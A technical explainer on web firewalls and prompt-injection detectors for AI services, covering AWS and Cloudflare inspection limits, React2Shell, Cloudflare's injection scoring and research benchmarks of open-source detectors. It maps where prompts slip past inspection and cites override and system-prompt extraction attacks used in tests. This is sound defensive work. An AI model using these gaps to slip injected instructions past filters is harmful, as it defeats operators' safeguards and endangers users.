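Every AWS WAF rule that inspects bodies has a setting for bodies over the limit, and AWS offers three options.

*Continue* applies the rule to the part of the request the WAF received. If no rule blocks the request, the host service sends all of it to the application, including the part the WAF never received. Customers must choose an option in the AWS web console, but *Continue* is the default elsewhere, so an operator who configures the firewall with a script may be using it without having thought about it.

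With *Match*, AWS WAF treats an oversize request as matching the rule without evaluating the rule's criteria. In a blocking rule, this amounts to a size limit.

*No match* treats the request as not matching the rule, again without evaluating the criteria. This is a poor choice for a blocking rule, because the rule then doesn't inspect even the first 8 KB of an oversize body. It makes more sense in a firewall that blocks by default and has rules to allow certain contents. An oversize request doesn't match those rules, so the firewall blocks it.

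For the Langflow virtual patch, Match is clearly right, because visitors to a public flow have no reason to send long requests. On a chat endpoint, it would block many legitimate requests. A page of English is roughly 3,000 bytes, so an 8 KB limit allows less than three pages and a 64 KB limit about 21. A lawyer who pasted in a 30-page contract would get an error message, as would anyone in a long enough conversation if the interface resends the history.

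AWS recommends writing rules that allow only the oversize requests the application needs, placing them first, and blocking all other oversize requests. AWS acknowledges that its WAF can't inspect the whole of the requests exempted this way. An allow rule also ends the evaluation, so an exempted request skips every later rule. An operator should therefore keep the exemption narrow, for example to the chat path and to logged-in users, and put any rate limits ahead of it. Rule groups written by someone else may handle long bodies differently from what the operator wants, so AWS suggests putting a separate size rule in front of them.

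The application can close much of the gap itself. If it accepts bodies of up to B bytes and the firewall's inspection window is W bytes, up to B − W bytes can reach it uninspected. Login, search and administration pages rarely need more than 8 KB, so the operator can set B at or below W for them. Chat and upload endpoints need a large B, so the application has to do the inspection there, and it already holds the complete prompt in memory.

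### gRPC and HTTP/2

The figures so far assume that the WAF can inspect the body, but AWS WAF doesn't support body inspection for gRPC. Programs use this protocol to call functions on other machines, normally by sending compact binary messages, and model servers such as Triton offer it alongside ordinary HTTP. A gRPC request bypasses every rule that inspects bodies, although rules about addresses, headers or request rates still apply. A larger inspection window doesn't help, and presumably neither does a rule against oversize bodies, since that is also a body rule. A company that relies on AWS WAF to protect a model server would do better to accept only JSON from outside and keep gRPC for traffic between its own machines.

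HTTP/2 splits a body into pieces called frames, which can arrive at different times. For HTTP/2 traffic that a load balancer forwards, AWS offers two settings for when the firewall starts inspecting. "Inspect immediately", the default, uses whatever data has arrived, while "Inspect after sufficient data" waits for more frames. AWS recommends waiting for most applications, but not for those that stream in both directions. Their clients expect a response before they have finished sending, so waiting could make the connection time out.

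AWS introduced this choice because a crafted request made of several frames could lead its WAF to inspect only part of the body. AWS disclosed the flaw on 29 June in the bulletin *CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026). The company fixed CloudFront, but customers with load balancers need to review their setting. NIST's *CVE-2026-13763 Detail* gives "Inspect after sufficient data" as the remedy and classifies the flaw as an inconsistent interpretation of HTTP requests. More generally, attacks can get through when a WAF and an application parse the same request differently.

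The new setting became available on 22 May, more than five weeks before the bulletin explained its security purpose. An operator who noticed it in early June could easily have taken it for a performance setting and kept the default. AWS reported no attack that used the flaw. A voice assistant that streams in both directions may have to keep the default anyway, and its operator should assume that the WAF sometimes inspects only the start of what a user sends.

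### Images, audio and uploaded files

JSON carries only text, so a client that puts a picture in a JSON body usually encodes it in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. A 300 KB photograph becomes 400 KB of text. With a 64 KB window, the WAF reads only the first 48 KB of the photograph and none of the user's question if it comes after the picture. Audio has the same problem. One minute of speech at 64 kilobits per second is 480 KB, or 640 KB in base64.

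Reading the whole request wouldn't help much with images or audio, because rules that search for words find only a jumble of letters and digits in base64. To find an instruction written on a sign in a photograph, a filter would have to decode the base64, decompress the image and recognise the writing. For audio, it would have to transcribe the speech. Images altered to make a model misclassify them are even harder to detect, since they contain no writing.

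Base64 text can also cause false alarms. It uses 64 characters, so if a rule ignores case, as CRS rules commonly do, each position has about a 1 in 32 chance of matching a given letter. A particular four-letter string therefore has about a 1 in 3 chance of appearing somewhere in 400,000 random characters, and a six-letter string about 1 in 2,700. Rule writers use longer and more specific patterns for this reason, but a package of several hundred rules still has many chances to match by accident.

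Browsers often send uploaded files as multipart bodies, which contain the raw file between separator lines. That avoids base64, but a PDF or Word document usually stores its text in compressed form, so a WAF still can't search that text without unpacking the file. Many applications upload files directly to cloud storage and put only a file identifier in the chat request, so a WAF in front of the chat endpoint never receives the file. Newer products that scan prompts may not cover these cases either. Cloudflare's, for example, scans only JSON bodies. The practical place to check a document for hidden instructions is after the application has extracted its text and before that text enters the prompt.

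### WebSockets and streamed answers

Live chat and voice services often use WebSockets. According to AWS's *Use WebSockets with CloudFront distributions*, the client first sends a regular HTTP request to change protocol. The connection then stays open, and either side can send data at any time.

According to Cloudflare's documentation, its WAF applies rules to the opening request and inspects nothing after the connection is established. For real-time connections in AppSync, its service for supplying apps with data, AWS similarly supports WAF inspection only for the message that registers a subscription. A firewall with these limits can still check who is connecting and from where, but it can't inspect what the user writes afterwards. Its rate limits are also much less useful, because a thousand prompts sent over one connection count as a single request.

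A WAF can be built to inspect WebSocket messages. Fastly, another provider of edge services, describes one that does so if the customer runs Fastly's agent as a reverse proxy and turns the feature on. The feature covers messages that contain text, so it would not cover the audio that a voice assistant sends as binary data.

Answers from the model are also hard to filter, because chat services commonly stream them as server-sent events. The server keeps one HTTP response open and sends the text in small pieces, often a word or less at a time, so a filter has to delay the text or judge it in fragments.

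A filter can catch a secret with a fixed format by delaying the output very briefly. If a company's keys are 40 characters long, the filter can always hold back the latest 39 characters and check them together with each new piece before releasing anything older, so that no part of a key gets out. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 200 characters a second, so the reader waits about a fifth of a second longer.

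Meaning has no fixed length. A classifier may need several sentences to distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a poison. If the filter holds back h tokens and the model produces r tokens a second, the delay is

d = h / r

At 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the answer by 2 seconds, which many users would accept. Holding back a complete 1,000-token answer delays it by 20 seconds.

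Cloudflare lets customers make part of this decision. Its *Control request and response body buffering in Configuration Rules* (2026) describes two modes for responses. In the standard mode, Cloudflare can inspect a prefix of the response, and in the other it streams the response to the client without inspection. Neither mode covers a secret that appears late in a long answer. Requests have a third mode, which buffers the entire body before forwarding it, but the announcement doesn't state that the WAF inspects the whole buffer.

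### React2Shell: a rule before the announcement

React is a widely used JavaScript library for building web interfaces, including chat interfaces, and Next.js is a framework based on it. On 3 December 2025 the React team disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, a feature that runs part of an interface on the server. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, the server deserialised request data without validating it properly, so an attacker could run JavaScript on the server with a single request and no login. This is the same kind of fault as the unsafe use of pickle in model servers, except that the harmful data arrived over ordinary HTTP, where a WAF could inspect it.

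Cloudflare had advance notice from security partners. On the day of the disclosure, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it had deployed blocking rules for free and paying customers at 17:00 GMT on 2 December and had seen no attempted attacks before the public announcement. It still urged customers to update React and Next.js immediately. The first version of the rule described only a general type of attack, which probably kept it from revealing the flaw early. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) added the flaw's number to the description on 3 December and left the detection unchanged.

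The virtual patch for React2Shell came before the advisory, whereas any patch of this kind for Langflow had to come after. The early start was fortunate because scanning and attacks began within hours of the disclosure. Cloudflare then added another rule to stop attacks that bypassed the first, and released an improved detection on 10 December. Microsoft employee yuvalpery (2025) posted suggested rules in *Protect against React RSC CVE-2025-55182 with Azure Web Application Firewall (WAF)* on 4 December and promised to update them as new variants of the attack appeared. The post had reached version 6.0 by 8 December.

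Cloudflare counted 582 million matches on its two main React2Shell rules between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Several of the most common senders identified themselves as security scanners or companies' own security teams, so much of the traffic was probably people checking whether they or their clients were vulnerable.

Cloudflare's brief describes attackers probing government sites, universities, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of password managers. It doesn't list AI applications as a separate target group, but that doesn't show that attackers avoided them. The operator of a chat service built on Next.js has to check which versions of React and Next.js the service ran in early December.

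### A larger buffer and an outage

The new rules could examine only the part of a request body that Cloudflare's proxy held in memory, which was at most 128 KB and less on some plans. Next.js applications accept bodies of up to 1 MB by default, so an attack placed beyond that part could still reach the application. On 5 December Cloudflare began raising its limit on all plans to 1 MB, which matched the Next.js default (*Increased WAF payload limit for all plans*, 2025).

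Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem the same day, because the work had led to an outage. Its engineers were rolling out the larger buffer gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules didn't support the new size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off, using a configuration system that updates every server within seconds instead of gradually.

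The tool relied on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. Cloudflare had a kill switch for misbehaving rules but had never used it on a rule with that action. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the older version of Cloudflare's proxy still tried to read the results of the rules that hadn't run. The object it needed didn't exist, so the proxy failed. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, it returned errors for almost every request to the affected sites, which accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves.

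The emergency change to the firewall led to the outage, although the larger buffer did not itself cause it. The fault had existed in the proxy's code for years. It took down only sites that used both the older proxy and the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, the company's main package of WAF rules. It affected those sites whether or not they used React, so a site that was not vulnerable to React2Shell could go offline because of the response to it. An application's own patch can also fail, but that risk is limited to the application.

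It was Cloudflare's second large outage in three weeks. On 19 December Cloudflare (2025) announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to keep one mistake from spreading across its network. In the post-mortem, Cloudflare had already promised gradual rollouts for such configuration data and components that fail open, meaning that after an error they return to a known good state or let traffic pass without scoring it. A WAF that fails open keeps a chat service online during a fault, but a service that depends on a virtual patch is exposed for as long as the fault lasts. Cloudflare expected to let customers choose whether some of its services fail open.

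### Back to smaller windows

Cloudflare later lowered the limit from 1 MB back to 128 KB on its Enterprise plan and 8 KB on its Professional and Business plans. According to its *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the increase to 1 MB had caused a surge in false positives, particularly in the Managed Ruleset and Cloudflare's version of the OWASP rules, which disrupted customers' traffic. Free customers kept 1 MB because their false positives hadn't increased, and paying customers can still get it on request.

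Cloudflare didn't explain the surge in detail, but longer text gives rules more chances to match by accident. If each kilobyte of harmless text has a probability q of triggering some rule, and the kilobytes are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false match in n kilobytes is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.01%, P is 0.08% for an 8 KB body, 1.3% for 128 KB and 9.7% for 1 MB. The value of q is invented and real text isn't independent, but a longer body is still more likely to match a rule. Cumulative scoring has a similar effect, since a long body can match several unrelated rules whose points together reach the threshold. Free customers probably avoided this problem because they get a smaller set of rules. For instance, the rule that detects scanning for React2Shell was available only on paid plans.

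The number of attacks that the smaller windows missed is hard to determine. Of the requests that triggered Cloudflare's React2Shell rules, three quarters were 818 bytes or smaller, 90% were no larger than 2.7 KB, and 99% were no larger than 66.5 KB, although the largest was 375 MB. An 8 KB window would therefore have covered the whole body of at least 90% of these requests, and a 128 KB window at least 99%. But even 1% of 582 million is nearly six million requests. The figures also omit the most relevant cases, attacks hidden beyond the window, because a request was counted only if a rule found the attack in the part that the WAF read.

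Operators of AI services who choose the larger inspection window should expect more false positives than most, because users of coding assistants paste in the kind of code that generic rules are designed to detect. A specific rule, such as the one for React2Shell, is much less likely to match a prompt by accident. Operators can reasonably apply the specific rules to the full 1 MB and, at least at first, only log matches from the generic rules on the chat path.

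Operators who keep a smaller inspection limit can still detect when a request exceeds it. Cloudflare marks a body over the limit as truncated and records its full size, while the application still receives the whole body. A rule that blocks truncated bodies on every path except chat and uploads has the same effect as AWS's Match option. On the chat path, the application could use the same mark to identify the prompts it has to inspect itself.

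## Scoring prompts at the network edge: Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps

Cloudflare sells a set of prompt detectors that run as part of its WAF. They assign scores and categories to each prompt, and customers write WAF rules that act on the results.

Cloudflare announced the product in 2024 as Firewall for AI. Molteni's *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* explained the need for it by comparing a language model with a bank's website. The website accepts a fixed set of operations, such as checking a balance, so the bank's security team can control each one, whereas the model accepts any sentence. The product became generally available as AI Security for Apps on 11 March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026).

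A request passes through five stages:

1. Cloudflare checks whether the request is going to an endpoint that uses a language model.
2. It locates the prompt in the JSON body.
3. Detectors examine the prompt for injection, personal data and unsafe topics.
4. Cloudflare writes the results into fields that WAF rules can use.
5. If one of the customer's rules matches, the WAF logs, challenges or blocks the request.

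Until the customer writes a rule, the product only records what it finds.

### Finding the AI endpoints

Large companies don't always know where they use language models, because developers keep adding features and changing providers. Some endpoints have recognisable paths, such as `/chat/completions`, but a product search or a property valuation tool may use a model without offering a chat window.

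Cloudflare therefore looks at how endpoints behave. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, most LLM endpoints take more than one second to respond, while most other endpoints take less, and 80% of LLM endpoints send data at less than 4 KB per second. The rate is low because models generate text slowly, although the JSON around each streamed fragment raises it. Health checks and QR code or invoice generators can be just as slow, so Cloudflare filters them out. Cloudflare's February 2026 product brief, *AI Security for Apps*, lists request paths and server-sent events among the other signals.

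This method needs traffic, so Cloudflare can't discover an endpoint on the day it opens. Cloudflare may also miss a small model that returns a one-word answer in a fraction of a second. Operators can add these endpoints by hand.

They should also check that each endpoint has the `cf-llm` label, because the detectors skip endpoints without it. The architecture document describes the labelling as automatic, but Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps* tells customers to save each discovered endpoint and add the label themselves.

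Discovery is free on every Cloudflare plan, but the detection results are a paid add-on to the Enterprise plan. In March 2026 Cloudflare intended to extend them to all plans "soon", but the overview page of the *AI Security for Apps* documentation still listed the restriction in late August.

### Finding the prompt in the request

A request body usually contains more than the prompt, and each model provider arranges the body differently. Cloudflare describes the formats it recognises in JSONPath, a notation for locating fields in JSON. For OpenAI and most other providers the path is `$.messages[*].content`, where `$` is the whole document and `[*]` means every item in the list. Anthropic's batch-processing interface nests prompts two levels deeper. Cloudflare also supports the standard formats of Google Gemini, Mistral, Cohere, xAI, DeepSeek and others.

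When a chat interface resends the whole conversation, the `[*]` passes the earlier messages to the detectors too, including any that an attacker has invented. But one harmless message with a bad score may then cause the WAF to block every later request in the conversation, unless the interface removes that message from the history. Huawei Cloud, whose WAF also checks prompts, gives an example path that selects only the last message. That avoids the repeated blocks but leaves the rest of the history unchecked.

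If a request matches no known format, Cloudflare scans the entire body. The company acknowledges that this can cause false positives, for example when a customer's name in a separate field triggers the detector for personal data. *Retest, Compare & Custom Extraction*, a training exercise for the product, uses a shopping assistant with this problem. Each request contains the customer's email address, the contents of the shopping cart and the prompt, which is nested three levels deep. Because the page adds the email address to every request, even someone asking for a product recommendation may trigger the detector. A rule that blocks personal data could then block every request to the assistant.

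The opposite error, missing part of the prompt, is harder to notice. Suppose a request body has a standard list of messages and a separate field containing a document, and the application later puts both into the prompt. Cloudflare would recognise the list but might never check the document. An operator can test for this by putting a made-up email address in one field at a time and checking whether Cloudflare reports personal data.

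Both problems would be easier to fix if customers could specify the path themselves. Molteni's 2024 announcement mentioned rules based on the prompt's location in the body. In the March 2026 announcement, Cloudflare listed "custom prompt extraction" among the new features but promised that customers would be able to define their own paths "soon".

There is little sign of a general release since then. Cloudflare's *AI Security* shows that in June 2026 the product's API had settings only for turning the product on or off and for custom topics. In November, Cloudflare's *Changelog* announced support for Terraform, a tool for managing settings as code, but covered only those two functions. The training exercise gives steps for setting a custom path but calls this a "newer capability" that some accounts may lack, so Cloudflare has probably given some customers early access.

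Other vendors already offer the setting. Alibaba Cloud customers enter one path for the prompt and another for the model's answer. Check Point's WAF needs the endpoint's path and the prompt's location, and Shay_Levin's *WAF — GenAI Security Settings Configuration Guide* shows administrators how to find them with a browser's developer tools. Manual configuration takes more work and can break when a developer renames a field, but it can handle a format the vendor has never encountered.

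### What the detectors produce

Cloudflare runs the detectors in parallel, each with a model for one kind of threat. Radwan and Deschamps describe the design during the product's test phase in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. To detect unsafe topics, they chose Llama Guard 3, an open model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe and name the category. They rejected lists of forbidden words, which they considered easy to bypass and unable to account for context. Llama Guard's training data doesn't cover events after its training, which is a weakness for topics such as elections.

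Parallel detectors add only as much delay as the slowest one. Cloudflare also set a limit of two seconds per analysis, after which it uses whatever results are ready. If the detectors take t₁, t₂, …, tₙ seconds, the delay is roughly

d = min(2, max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ))

If three detectors take 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, running them in parallel adds 0.5 seconds to the user's wait instead of 0.8. The time limit on detectors keeps the service responsive, but a detector that exceeds it contributes nothing to the decision, and the request may go through unchecked.

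The results go into the fields below, as Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* defines them. Each full name begins with `cf.llm.prompt.`

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `detected` | Whether the request contains a prompt |
| `injection_score` | Likelihood of prompt injection, from 1 to 99, where lower is riskier |
| `pii_detected`, `pii_categories` | Whether the prompt contains personal data, and which kinds |
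| `unsafe_topic_detected`, `unsafe_topic_categories` | Whether the prompt touches an unsafe topic, and which ones |
| `custom_topic_categories` | A score from 1 to 99 for each topic the customer has defined, where lower is more relevant |
| `token_count` | Estimated length of the prompt in tokens |

The personal data fields describe what the user has typed, not what the user is asking for. Cloudflare's set-up guide includes a test prompt that requests the phone number of the person with a certain email address. The detector reports an email address because that is the only personal data in the prompt. A request for every customer's phone number contains no personal data, so the detector would probably not flag it.

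By contrast, employees using the company assistant from the earlier example have good reason to mention customers' names and addresses, so its rule should block only certain categories, such as credit card numbers, or apply only to outsiders. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* includes a rule that accepts card and bank account numbers from a financial company's own network and blocks them from anywhere else.

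Custom topics let a company choose which subjects to detect in prompts. A retailer might want to know when customers ask about competitors. According to Cloudflare's *Set AI Security for Apps Custom Topics*, a company can define up to 20 topics per zone (usually one domain), each with a description of at most 50 characters. The description can contain only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a company can't write it in Japanese.

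Cloudflare estimates the token count with a general-purpose tokenizer, so it may differ from the model provider's count. Cloudflare's *Token counting* suggests a rule that blocks prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. That is about 16 KB of English, so the lawyer with a 30-page contract would again get an error message. Another rule limits prompts of more than 2,000 tokens to 10 a minute from each address. The count covers only the incoming prompt, so a token budget based on it would not account for a very long answer to a short request. If Cloudflare can't locate the prompt, it counts the tokens in the whole body.

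### What a score of 35 means

The injection score runs in the opposite direction to the CRS anomaly score, in which higher totals are worse. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* divides the scores into three bands:

| Score | Likelihood of injection | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | High | Strongly resembles known injection patterns |
| 20–49 | Moderate | Has some characteristics of an injection attempt |
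| 50–99 | Low | Appears to be a normal prompt |

Cloudflare chose a score over a yes-or-no result because some prompts are ambiguous. For example, a request for help with a story may look like an injection attempt if a character gives orders to a computer.

Cloudflare's documentation suggests blocking scores below 20 for a conservative rule, below 30 for a moderate rule and below 50 for a strict rule. Only the strict rule would block a prompt with a score of 35. Cloudflare also gives an example of a rule that challenges requests with scores below 40 instead of blocking them, so the sender of this prompt would have to pass a check designed to tell people from programs.

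A score of 35 doesn't mean a prompt has a 35% or 65% chance of being an attack. Cloudflare's documentation doesn't state how often prompts with a given score are malicious, and that rate would depend on how many attacks the service receives.

A special value of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. Since 100 is above every threshold, an unscored request passes all three rules. This would presumably happen if a detector exceeded its time limit or a label were missing.

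Operators can monitor this with a rule of their own:

`cf.llm.prompt.injection_score eq 100 and http.request.uri.path eq "/api/chat"`

If the rule for unscored requests starts to match often, scoring has stopped working for some of the traffic. Blocking them would keep unchecked prompts from reaching the model, but a fault in the detectors would then take down the chat service.

### A rule with two scores

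Cloudflare recommends combining the injection score with other information to reduce false positives. One of its examples uses the bot score, which estimates whether a program or a person sent the request. Low values again mean trouble, in this case a probable program:

`cf.llm.prompt.injection_score lt 30 and cf.bot_management.score lt 20`

The abbreviation `lt` stands for "less than", and the rule applies only if both conditions are true. The scores in these four cases are invented:

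| Request | Injection score | Bot score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script sends a well-known injection | 8 | 3 | Block |
| A person types the same injection in a browser | 8 | 90 | Pass |
| A script sends an ambiguous prompt | 35 | 3 | Pass |
| A novelist asks for help with a scene about a robot | 25 | 90 | Pass |

The rule lets through the novelist, whom the moderate threshold alone would have blocked, but also a person who types an obvious attack.

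Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score below 30 and 5% of harmless requests look automated. If the two are independent, the combined rule, which blocks only requests that meet both conditions, wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. But if 40% of attacks come from programs, the rule misses at least 60% of attacks, however good the injection detector is. A sensible compromise is to block all prompts with scores below 20 and apply the combined rule to those from 20 to 29.

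The bot score is less useful for an AI service that other companies' software calls directly. Its legitimate requests all come from programs, so the second condition may be true of nearly all of them. The customer's account and past behaviour are probably better signals here.

### Logging before blocking

Cloudflare advises customers to start with a rule that logs, but does not block, prompts that score below 40. They should then review the logged prompts and lower the threshold if many are harmless, or raise it if the rule misses attacks. They should switch the rule from logging to blocking only when they are satisfied with the results.

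This procedure is better at revealing false positives than missed attacks. A rule that logs scores below 40 records nothing about an injection with a score of 60, so the operator can't tell from the log that the threshold is too low. To find missed attacks, the operator has to log a sample of all prompts for a while, or compare Cloudflare's results with the application's own records of misuse.

To review prompts, the customer also needs a copy of them. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes a ready-made set of three rules for personal data, unsafe topics and prompt injection. When any rule matches, Cloudflare logs the full request body and encrypts it with the customer's key. The customer can't adjust the score at which the injection rule matches.

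Custom rules give the customer that control, but according to the same page they log only information about the request, not the prompt. This is probably out of date, because Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* reports that Cloudflare extended its encrypted logging to custom rules for Enterprise customers on 12 November 2026. Customers should restrict who holds the decryption key, since a log of prompts that triggered the personal data rule will contain personal data.

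### What the detectors do not read

The detectors scan only requests that declare their content as JSON, a limitation that Cloudflare's overview still listed as of late August 2026. They skip gRPC calls to a model server and documents that a browser uploads as multipart forms. Some web frameworks read a body as JSON whatever its declared type, so a prompt declared as another format could reach the model unscanned. The application should therefore refuse requests on its chat path that don't declare JSON.

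The second gap is content that the application retrieves after the request passes the firewall. Cloudflare can score an employee's question to the company assistant, but not an email that the assistant loads to answer it.

A company could close part of this gap by also sending the traffic between its application and its model server through Cloudflare. The detectors would then receive the assembled prompt, including the retrieved passages. But every such request would come from the company's own application, so the bot score and the user's address would no longer help distinguish attackers from employees. The prompt would also include the developer's instructions, which a detector might mistake for an injection.

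The third gap concerns the model's answers, and Cloudflare's descriptions conflict on whether the product inspects them. Cloudflare's *Firewall for AI*, an older product brief, claims that it inspects both requests and responses. One-line summaries in the index of Cloudflare's *WAF* documentation also mention responses in connection with personal data and token counts.

The detailed pages suggest a narrower scope, limited to prompts. All eight fields describe the prompt, the token count excludes the answer, and neither logging mode records answers. Radwan and Deschamps listed handling model responses as future work, and the current overview still describes only scans of incoming requests.

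Cloudflare has a separate set of WAF rules, called Sensitive Data Detection, that does check responses. According to Molteni, it searches for financial information, such as credit card numbers, and secrets, such as API keys. These have recognisable formats. The rules would not catch an answer that reveals a confidential plan in ordinary sentences or gives dangerous advice.

### The case for a filter at the edge

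The best argument for a product like this is that it applies one policy to every model a company uses. Safety controls vary by model provider, and a company may have a dozen teams that each choose their own model. If one team replaces its model, the rule at the edge stays the same. Rick Radinger of Newfold Digital, which runs the web hosts Bluehost and HostGator, makes this case in Cloudflare's announcement. Most of Newfold's teams build their own safeguards, but he expects gaps because they move so quickly, and he wants the firewall as a "fail-safe". He was looking forward to using the product, so he explains why a customer would want it but reports no results.

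Vendors also promise protection without code changes. This is largely true of detection, as long as the application uses a format that Cloudflare recognises, but blocking requires a small change to every application before the first rule takes effect. By default, Cloudflare responds to a blocked request with an HTML page, which can break a chat interface that expects JSON. Cloudflare's example rules therefore come with error-handling code that gives the user a polite message instead.

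A third advantage is that the firewall has information about the whole connection. Cloudflare gives the example of an injection attempt from an address that has also been probing the login page, with a browser fingerprint (a set of technical traits that identifies the software) known from earlier attacks. A detector that receives only the prompt can't use this information. It helps most against automated campaigns, little against a careful person with an ordinary browser, and not at all against an indirect injection, where the connection belongs to an innocent employee.

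### Akamai, Fastly and the lack of test results

Akamai, another large provider of edge services, also offers a Firewall for AI. According to Akamai's *Protect your AI apps*, it checks both prompts and answers. Customers whose applications run on Akamai's edge platform link it to their existing security settings, while customers elsewhere connect through an API, which probably requires work on the application. In February 2026, Akamai offered it only in limited availability.

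Fastly sells a broader package. The summary of Fastly's *AI Feeling Out of Control?* advertises cost controls, "edge-based threat protection" and visibility into how a company uses models.

| Vendor | Position | Traffic inspected | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Its reverse proxy at the edge | Requests with JSON bodies | None in its announcements or documentation |
| Akamai | Its edge platform, or a programming interface for applications elsewhere | Prompts and answers | None in its product description |
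| Fastly | Its edge network | Not specified in its summary | None in its summary |

Akamai also checks the model's answer, so it can catch an attack that its prompt detector missed. Without error rates for both products, though, a buyer can't tell whether Akamai's two checks catch more attacks than Cloudflare's one.

Cloudflare calls a threshold of 30 a "good balance for most applications" but gives no true-positive or false-positive rate to support this. The closest thing to a test is the training exercise, in which participants send six prompts before and after turning on four blocking rules. The rules should block all four unwanted prompts and let both ordinary ones through. But the course's designers chose the prompts to demonstrate the rules, so the exercise confirms only that the rules are working.

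Operators can estimate the false-positive rate on their own traffic. If a service receives 100,000 prompts in a week, a logging rule flags 400, and reviewers judge 380 of those harmless, the rate is about 0.4%. The true-positive rate is harder to measure because the operator needs a set of known attacks that the vendor didn't use to train the detector.

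## How prompt detectors perform when tested

Cloudflare publishes no error rates for its prompt detectors, so the best evidence on how well such products work comes from researchers' tests of other detectors, most of them open-source. Their results vary greatly. One widely used classifier caught 97% of the attacks in one test and 2% in another, at similar false-positive rates. The results depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much, because on a real service they may outnumber attacks by thousands to one.

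### Four ways to recognise an attack

The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which search a prompt for phrases common in attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. An operator can tell exactly why a rule matched, but an attacker can avoid a match by rewording the order. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), by the developers of an open-source detector, reports results on three public collections with more than 8,000 attacks in total, none of which they had used to design the detector. The paper puts the ceiling for pattern matching at 35% to 45% for subtle indirect injections, but this figure comes from three collections and is not a proven limit.

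Similarity detectors compare each prompt with a store of known attacks. An embedding model first turns every text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The detector then calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector a and each stored vector b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between a prompt's vector and a stored attack's vector is 1 if they point the same way. The detector raises an alarm if the prompt's similarity to the closest stored attack exceeds a threshold. This can catch a reworded version of a known attack, and operators can add each new attack they confirm, but an attack unlike any in the store will probably pass.

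Fine-tuned classifiers are small language models that developers train on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifier outputs a probability that a prompt is an attack, and the operator sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Because the classifier learns general features of attacks, it can recognise some attacks that were not in its training data. It can also learn shortcuts, such as treating a single word as proof of an attack.

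A general-purpose language model can also judge whether a prompt is an attack. The operator writes instructions that explain what counts as an attack, adds the user's prompt and asks the model for a verdict. No training is necessary, and the operator can change the policy by editing the instructions. However, because the judge is also a language model, an attack in the prompt may work on it too.

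Judges are also much slower. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, and Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, timed several detectors:

| Detector | Time per prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned classifiers | 4 to 16 milliseconds | Li and Liu |
| Small fine-tuned classifiers on a laptop chip | 40 milliseconds | Le and colleagues |
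| Llama Guard 3 | 0.8 seconds | Li and Liu |
| General-purpose models of 2025 as judges | 1.4 to 5.9 seconds | Le and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as judge | 7.9 seconds | Li and Liu |

The detectors ran on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Llama Guard 3 needed about 23 times as much computation per prompt as a typical small classifier. Some of the judges would exceed the two-second limit that Cloudflare sets for its detectors.

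Small classifiers also have a limited inspection window. Li and Liu trained theirs on inputs of at most 512 tokens, about 2 KB of English, so an operator has to split longer texts into pieces and check each one. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra kilobyte did for Cloudflare's WAF rules. The lawyer's 30-page contract would need about 44 pieces. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it would flag about 4% of harmless contracts of that length.

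### Three open-source systems on the same attacks

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source detection systems, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, which between them use all four methods. They built a document assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and wrote prompts that made it reveal its system instructions (the developer's instructions to the model). They combined five known techniques into 11 classes of attack and kept 1,000 successful prompts from each class. The test set contained these 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

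| Detector | Method | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil | Pattern rules | 24.8% | 0% |
| Rebuff | Pattern rules | 33% | 0% |
| Vigil | Similarity | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Rebuff | Similarity | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| LLM Guard | Classifier, threshold 0.92 | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil | Classifier, threshold 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Vigil | Classifier, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% |
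| Rebuff | GPT-3.5 as judge | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| Rebuff | GPT-4o as judge | 86.8% | 2.1% |

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same classifier from the security company Protect AI, but Vigil's threshold is adjustable, while LLM Guard's is set in its code. At the strictest setting, Vigil's false-positive rate was about a ninth of LLM Guard's, and its detection rate was three percentage points lower. When LLM Guard checked each sentence separately, its false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 15.7%, as expected when a detector has more pieces of text to judge.

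The similarity detectors did best on attacks that resembled those in their store. When Gakh and Bahsi added disguised attacks to Rebuff's store, its detection rate for one class of them rose from about 72% to almost 100%. Adding known attacks is useful against attackers who copy each other, but the improvement is little evidence of how the detector would handle a new technique.

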